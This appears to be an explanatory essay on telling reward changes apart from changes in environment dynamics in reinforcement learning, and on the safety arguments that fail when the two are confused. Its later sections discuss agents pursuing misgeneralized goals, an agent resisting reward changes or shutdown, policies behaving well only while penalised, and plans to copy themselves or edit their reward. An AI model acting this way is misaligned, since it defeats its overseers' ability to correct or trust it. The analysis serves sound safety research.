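3. For each combination of state, action and step number, the method keeps a list of the rewards received. It also keeps a list for each possible next state, adding a 1 if the action led there and a 0 if it didn't.
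4. After each new entry, a statistical test considers every point at which the list could be split and checks whether two averages fit it much better than one.
5. If any list fails the test, the method restarts the learning algorithm and empties all the lists.

The two swaps in the maze change the agent's values by the same amount, but they take different amounts of evidence to detect. Suppose every list for leaving B has 20 entries when the change happens, and we divide all rewards by 10 because the method needs rewards between 0 and 1. With the test settings from the paper's experiments, swapping the destinations triggers the transition test after 4 more entries, because entries in the list for X change from all ones to all zeros. Swapping the payments triggers the reward test only after 20 more entries, because the rewards fall only from 1 to 0.4.

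The reward test can raise an alarm even when only the dynamics have changed. The method sorts rewards by state and action but not by next state, so the rewards for leaving B also fall after the destinations swap. With enough entries, that swap would set off both tests. Sorting the rewards by next state as well would solve this.

*DARLING* restarts everything after either alarm, so it doesn't use the diagnosis. After the payments swap, it discards lists that still correctly show where each action leads.

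Gerogiannis and colleagues tested the method in ten environments, with 50,000 runs in each, and it earned more reward than every competing method. One competitor, MASTER, looks for changes indirectly, by testing whether the agent is doing worse than theory allows. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that even in their simplest settings, MASTER would need more than 10¹⁹ runs before its test could detect anything. They also report an error in the mathematical analysis of MASTER.

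*DARLING*'s guarantee assumes that changes are far enough apart to detect and that random actions reach every state often enough. The experiments broke these assumptions in almost all cases, and the hardest setting averaged 659 changes. The results suggest that the method works even when these assumptions fail, but they don't test the guarantee.

### Budgets for change

Some methods use a variation budget, a limit on the total amount of change, to decide how quickly to discard old data, without trying to detect individual changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) uses one budget for rewards and another for transitions. The first limits the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any reward at each step. The second does the same for the largest change in any set of transition probabilities. If we again divide the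 maze's rewards by 10 and count them by the state entered, the payments swap uses 0.6 of the reward budget and the destinations swap uses 2 of the transition budget.

The algorithm estimates rewards and transition probabilities from a window of recent steps. It gives each estimate a margin of error, and adds an extra margin for the transition probabilities only. It then plans as if the most favourable combination within those margins were true.

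The reason is that an average of old and new rewards lies somewhere between them, while an average of old and new transitions can describe an environment unlike either. Cheung and colleagues give an example with two states, where one action always crosses to the other state and another stays put. The environment keeps swapping the two actions' effects, and the agent happens to choose the one that stays put almost every time. From a window of 100 steps, the agent estimates that one action crosses with probability 1/26 and the other never does, so it expects to need about 26 steps to cross, although it could always have crossed in one. The extra margin lets it consider that crossing may be easier than it estimated.

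More recent work uses both budgets but does not always keep them separate. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures them separately for an agent without a model, while *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) adds them together. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, multiplies the transition budget by the number of steps in a run before adding it to the reward budget, because transition changes also affect the values of earlier steps. In the two-step maze, the payments swap would count as 0.6 and the destinations swap as 4. A combined total helps to bound the agent's losses, but it does not show which kind of change occurred.

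### Changes that the agent's behaviour hides

Even a complete record can't reveal a change in something the agent never tries. If the agent always goes to B, its records stay the same whether C starts leading to an empty room or the reward at Y rises to 100.

*The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer, 2017) reports an experiment in which people learned to cross a grid with hidden walls. The researchers then blocked the best path in about a third of the test trials, and participants discovered the block only if they tried that path.

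Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study the same problem in machines. A robot may have a weak joint that its present task doesn't use but a later task will. Their method sends test signals to one part at a time, compares each response with those predicted for a healthy and a faulty part, and updates the probability that each part is faulty. It estimates how bad the fault is only when the evidence favours one part. The search for the fault never uses this estimate, so an error in the estimate can't misdirect the search.

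The method then prepares a policy for each possible future task and makes a cautious estimate of the policy's return. At 90 per cent confidence, the estimate is the predicted average minus three standard deviations, so an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 gives 70. If the estimate is below the required minimum, the robot uses a safe fallback. Nguyen and Huynh assume that at most one part has changed, and they consider only changes in the dynamics.

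### When the diagnosis is wrong

Suppose someone swaps the destinations in the maze, and a planning agent that still has its old model goes to B and collects 4. An engineer sees the low reward, assumes the rewards have changed, and edits the reward predictor to give 4 for X and 10 for Y. The agent now calculates that going to B is worth 3.6 and going to C is worth 9. It goes to C and receives 10, as it predicted.

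The repair seems to have worked, but the agent now has two errors that cancel. It wrongly believes that C leads to Y and that Y gives 10. Then a direct door opens from A to Y.

| | Agent's belief after the repair | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| B leads to | X | Y |
| C leads to | Y | X |
| Entering X pays | 4 | 10 |
| Entering Y pays | 10 | 4 |
| Value of going to B | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Value of going to C | 9 | 9 |
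| Value of the new door to Y | 10 | 4 |

The agent expects 10 from the door, so it takes the door and receives 4, although going to C would have been worth 9. If the engineer had corrected the transition model instead, the agent would have valued the door at 4 and gone to C.

Further learning might not have prevented this. Each trip through C would teach the agent that C leads to X and that X gives 10. But the agent wouldn't visit Y on these trips, so its reward predictor could keep predicting 10 for Y until the door opened.

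The opposite mistake can last even longer. Suppose the rewards at X and Y swap, but the engineer instead edits the transition model so that B leads to Y and C leads to X. The agent again goes to C and receives the 10 it expects. When the door to Y opens, the agent values it at 4 and ignores it, although going through would now give 10. The agent loses only 1 compared with the best choice, but because it never enters the door, it never gets a surprising reward that would reveal the mistake.

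In both cases, the engineer could have found the error before the door opened by checking where the agent ended up. On its first trip through C after either repair, the agent received the reward it expected but arrived in the wrong room.

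## Which safety arguments fail when the two changes are confused?

Safety arguments about trained agents often assume that a new goal also ruins an agent's skills, or that practice with one kind of change prepares it for the other. Five such arguments fail in their general form, but a narrower version of each holds. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments where an agent pursued the wrong goal even though neither the reward function nor the dynamics had changed.

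### The coin that moved

The experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) count against the idea that every failure comes from misunderstanding either the dynamics or the reward. If that idea were right, an agent that bungles its task would have misunderstood how the world works, and an agent that skilfully does the wrong thing would have misunderstood what is worth doing. This strict division is a reconstruction. Langosco, Koch and colleagues claim only that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the dynamics and the reward function.

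The main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin. Ten training runs with different random seeds gave consistent results.

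Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

The reward function and the dynamics were the same in training and testing. The coin still gave 10, and every jump still had the same effect. Only the starting situation differed, because the coin began each level somewhere else. The agent's goal was already wrong in training, so it had not become outdated. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward there, and the agent learned to go right, which was apparently easier.

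If we describe each state only by the character's position, the test counts as a reward change instead, because the reward for reaching the right-hand wall appears to have fallen from 10 to 0. The agent makes the same mistake under either description.

Three other experiments followed the same pattern. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line (89 per cent of 102 runs, excluding those where the line blocked the way). A third agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained with twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

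### Why failures don't sort neatly

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward but pursuit of some goal explains its path better than a fixed set of reactions does. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for an agent that mostly wandered. They constructed these paths themselves, so the test shows only that the definition can separate clear cases. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

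This definition is based only on behaviour, and either kind of error can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the destinations in the example maze swap and a planning agent still has its old transition model. It goes through B by the shortest route, arrives at Y and gets a reward of 4. The agent would appear to pursue Y skilfully, so the definition would class this as goal misgeneralization, although the agent's reward predictor is perfect and only its knowledge of the dynamics is wrong. Conversely, the half-updated planners that moved back and forth between two goals looked incompetent, although their transition models were correct and only the reward had changed.

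A single agent can also have more than one wrong goal. The CoinRun agents had a policy and a critic. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to the end of a level than to other places, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then changed the dynamics by letting the character pass through the end wall. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran on through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had apparently learned "move right" while the critic had learned "get to the wall", and the difference showed only when the dynamics changed.

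The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a paper on how advanced systems might acquire unwanted goals, considers a planner with a biased reward predictor. A better transition model would make this planner more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. In the original maze, suppose the predictor wrongly assigns Y a reward of 12 and the transition model can't predict where B and C lead. The agent chooses at random and earns 6.3 on average. If engineers correct the transition model, the agent goes to Y every time and earns 3.6.

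Some remedies help with both kinds of failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then plan how to reach them. To judge a target, the agent must know whether it can reach it, which is a matter of capability. Better judgement therefore makes the agent less likely to pursue bad targets or fail to reach good ones.

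Errors about goals also have more than one source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" when the goal people give a system is an imperfect proxy for what they want. It uses "goal misgeneralisation" when the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training, and gives the moved coin as its example. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the reward function, which is well after misspecification and badly after misgeneralisation.

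Better labels alone won't prevent misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an agent trained on labels that are always correct might learn either to give correct answers or to give the answers its human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, and they differ only in cases the engineer would get wrong.

An agent can be right about where its actions lead but wrong about which outcomes are worth reaching, or the reverse. Researchers cannot tell which error an agent has made from the kind of change in the world or the way the failure looks alone. They need a test that varies either the reward or the dynamics and keeps the other fixed.

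### When goals and knowledge share the same weights

A critic could accept all this for agents with separate parts and still call the distinction useless for large neural networks. PlaNet has a transition model and a reward model, so we can ask which of them is wrong. A language model has one large set of weights, and nobody can identify which weights hold its goals. Training meant to change its goals may also change its knowledge. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* says that a single network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly, but leaves open how far existing networks do so. Even separate parts can depend on each other. When Orsula and colleagues updated a robot's transition model, they apparently made its frozen reward predictor unreliable.

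However, researchers can distinguish what a network is able to do from what it uses its abilities for without finding either in the weights. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. A model may show a capability when tested on it alone, then fail to use it fully in a larger task. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most were not fully goal-directed in this sense. Such a shortfall is not conclusive evidence of weak goal-directedness, because the model may lack the ability to combine several steps.

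Small networks provide clearer evidence. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had never required the agents to choose between two goals, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs.

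Brown and Young also predicted these preferences from each agent's training history, using a model with ten numbers per agent, although the networks had 4.8 million parameters. This suggests that a network's goals can have a simple structure even if nobody has located them, but it doesn't show that the network stores ten such numbers. The study also tested only one type of network on one kind of task, with one training run for each sequence of goals. In CoinRun, the policy and the critic learned different goals even though they shared the part of the network that processed images.

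The objection is much stronger against a claim about repair. If goals and knowledge share weights, engineers can't assume they can replace a network's goals and leave its knowledge intact, the way they might replace PlaNet's reward model.

### Incompetent and therefore harmless

A more reassuring argument is that an agent whose objective has changed will be incompetent and therefore harmless. This is also a reconstruction, but it has some merit. An agent develops its skills for a particular objective, and its stored values may mislead it under a new one. Serious harm would often require a long plan, which an agent that keeps contradicting itself can't carry out.

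The argument fails because a new objective doesn't erase the agent's knowledge of where its actions lead. The CoinRun agents had the wrong objective but still got past the enemies. If designers change the reward after freezing an agent's policy, the agent pursues the old objective as skilfully as before.

The nearest published argument is the "hot mess" theory of Sohl-Dickstein (2023), which proposes that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently. He describes people as a hot mess "with objectives that change over time". But people can change objectives without being incompetent, since someone who gives up law for medicine may be good at both.

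*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that an incoherent superintelligent system could still cause a catastrophe. It reports Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that applies a tenth of it coherently would then be twice as effective as a perfectly coherent system with a capability of 5.

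Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the theory on language models from 2025. They divided each model's errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that differs, and measured incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisier. The researchers also trained networks to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

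Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions could explain why longer reasoning is more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found more incoherence in longer answers to the same question.

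*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes another criticism that is harder to answer. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with very small errors could count as almost entirely incoherent and still achieve nearly everything it tries to do. Incoherence can also be reduced without changing the goal. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts by one model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again, but where it can, it could become more consistent in pursuing a wrong goal.

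The experiments also kept the objective fixed, and Hägele and colleagues believe it was well specified. They say that if the training objective were poorly specified, they would worry that the resulting bias would dominate as models improved. Their results therefore don't show what a capable agent does when its objective is wrong.

A weaker safety argument still holds when an agent no longer knows where its actions lead or has only partly updated its values. Such an agent will often be worse at carrying out long plans, which makes deliberate harm less likely but doesn't prevent accidents. When only the reward has changed and the agent has fully adapted to it, there is no reason to expect incompetence.

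### Practice with varied dynamics

Engineers often train agents in many randomised environments, a method called domain randomisation, so that the agents can cope with new environments. One might argue that such an agent will also cope with a revised objective, because it has learned to adapt instead of memorising a route. This argument too is a reconstruction. It has some support, because a reward function can be rewritten as another hidden feature of the environment.

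If the reward function never changes in training, the agent gains nothing by checking it. A robot may learn to estimate how slippery the floor is, because that affects its success, yet have no way to tell that its task has changed. Varied training helps only if it varies the thing that will later change. Agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels learned to deal with new arrangements of obstacles but not to look for the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced this failure.

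Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99 per cent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the best average return, so training that stops within 1 per cent of the best can settle on this policy. The mouse may then earn almost nothing after deployment if the cheese is usually elsewhere.

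Their remedy is to select training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and what the agent earns there. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains more on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum will also do nearly as well as possible under any mix of the levels, assuming it can see which level it is in.

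In two of the three test environments, ordinary domain randomization trained agents to pursue the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of training levels separated the true goal from the proxy. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. In the cheese and corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent. The most advanced method, given the exact regret, succeeded in all three environments even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals. Exact regret is rarely available, though, and in a version of the keys and chests task, the same method did worse than domain randomization when it used estimated regret.

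The method does not prepare an agent for a revised objective. The reward function stayed fixed throughout, and agents learned to pursue it more reliably. If the designers later wanted the mouse to go to a dish instead, a mouse that had learned perfectly to find cheese would still go to the cheese. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, where designers may well have made mistakes.

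We can still argue that practice prepares an agent for the kinds of change it has met, if the agent can tell which conditions now hold. In Grigsby and colleagues' tests, for example, ordinary meta-learning needed varied rewards as well as varied environments, while behavioural foundation models that did not estimate the dynamics could adapt only to new rewards.

### Replacing the reward of a model-based agent

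The most plausible of the five arguments is that a model-based agent's knowledge of the dynamics doesn't depend on its reward, so if its objective turns out to be wrong, its operators can replace the reward and let it replan. Jensen's simulated planner did this, but the general safety argument is a reconstruction.

It relies on an ambiguity in "replacing the reward". The reward function is a rule outside the agent, and the agent chooses actions using what it has learned. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on building agents that don't ruthlessly seek power, explains that an agent with a learned critic generally evaluates a complicated plan using its learned values, not the reward function. The reward function corrects those values only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or to edit the reward function.

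Even if operators replace the agent's reward predictor directly, the agent may still use values from the old reward, as the half-updated planners did, or its transition model may cover only what mattered under the old reward.

Training on a new reward can also leave old goals in place. Most of Brown and Young's agents trained in two stages of 3 million steps, first with one goal object and then usually with another. Values an agent had learned for the first object's colour and shape persisted after the second stage, even when the second object shared neither.

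A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training raises the goal's value to a fixed level, say 2, by changing both features' values equally. If an agent starts with every value at zero and trains on a black diamond, black and diamond each rise to 1. If it then trains on a red cross, red and cross also rise to 1. The black diamond is still worth 2, because the second stage did not lower the value of either of its features.

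| After training on | Black | Red | Diamond | Cross | Old goal's value | New goal's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Black diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Black diamond, then red diamond | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the last row, the two goals share a shape. The red diamond already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 0.5 to each of its features. This also raises the black diamond's value to 2.5, so the agent prefers its old goal to the one it has just trained on. The agent would do well throughout the second stage because no maze there contained a black diamond.

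Brown and Young found the same tendencies in their real agents, where shared features grew stronger and new features gained less value than they otherwise would have. Their full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. A version that ignored the order of the two stages predicted preferences almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents. The agents were model-free, so the experiment shows what training on a new reward can leave behind but doesn't test replacing a reward predictor.

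Operators can redirect a model-based agent if they replace the reward predictor it plans with and recompute everything it learned from the old one. They also need to check its transition model in the states the new reward will lead it to. If the new reward is also wrong, a good transition model will only help the agent pursue it.

### Resisting a change of reward

The claim that an agent will resist having its reward changed has the most published support. Langosco and colleagues warn that an advanced system with a misaligned goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down, and they cite earlier work on why many goals would give a system reasons to seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a cost to an agent whatever its goal. The reasoning is that an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps that goal, so a capable agent that expects its goal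 to change has a reason to prevent the change.

This reasoning treats a reward change as an event in the environment that the agent can predict and influence. An ordinary agent's model includes no such event. An agent can resist a reward change only if its model represents the change and its actions can affect it. Even then, of the three agents with modifiable rewards, only the one that judged by its current reward and predicted its later behaviour avoided the designers.

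The argument also needs to specify what the agent would protect. Suppose a CoinRun agent could understand and influence its own training, and its designers announced that the coin would now give no reward. If the agent wants to go right, it would have no reason to object to the announcement, since the coin was never its goal, but it would have a reason to object to further training that might stop it from going right. *The Veto Variable* therefore ties this incentive to the objective the agent has acquired, which may differ from the one its designers specified.

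People sometimes, in effect, edit their own reward function to match their values instead of protecting it. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. Many people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason, although taking them would be rewarding. An artificial agent with learned values might also want to change its reward function, which would make it harder for its designers to predict what it will end up trying to do.

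Resistance might look like good behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that a policy with misaligned goals could behave well for as long as it expects people to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward in training, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. The policy would need to know a good deal about its own situation, and the paper presents this scenario as a forecast about more advanced systems.

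How far an agent would go to keep its present goals is a separate question. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that some misalignment in artificial agents would be unsurprising, but that it would take much more for an agent to value its goals enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. An agent with a weak preference for keeping its present goals might take a slightly longer route around its designers, but not fight them.

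The version of the argument that still holds applies to an agent that judges the future by its present values, expects a change to alter its later behaviour, and can do something about it. Such an agent has a reason to prevent changes to those values, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. The same agent might accept or even request a new reward function if it expected the function to leave its values unchanged.
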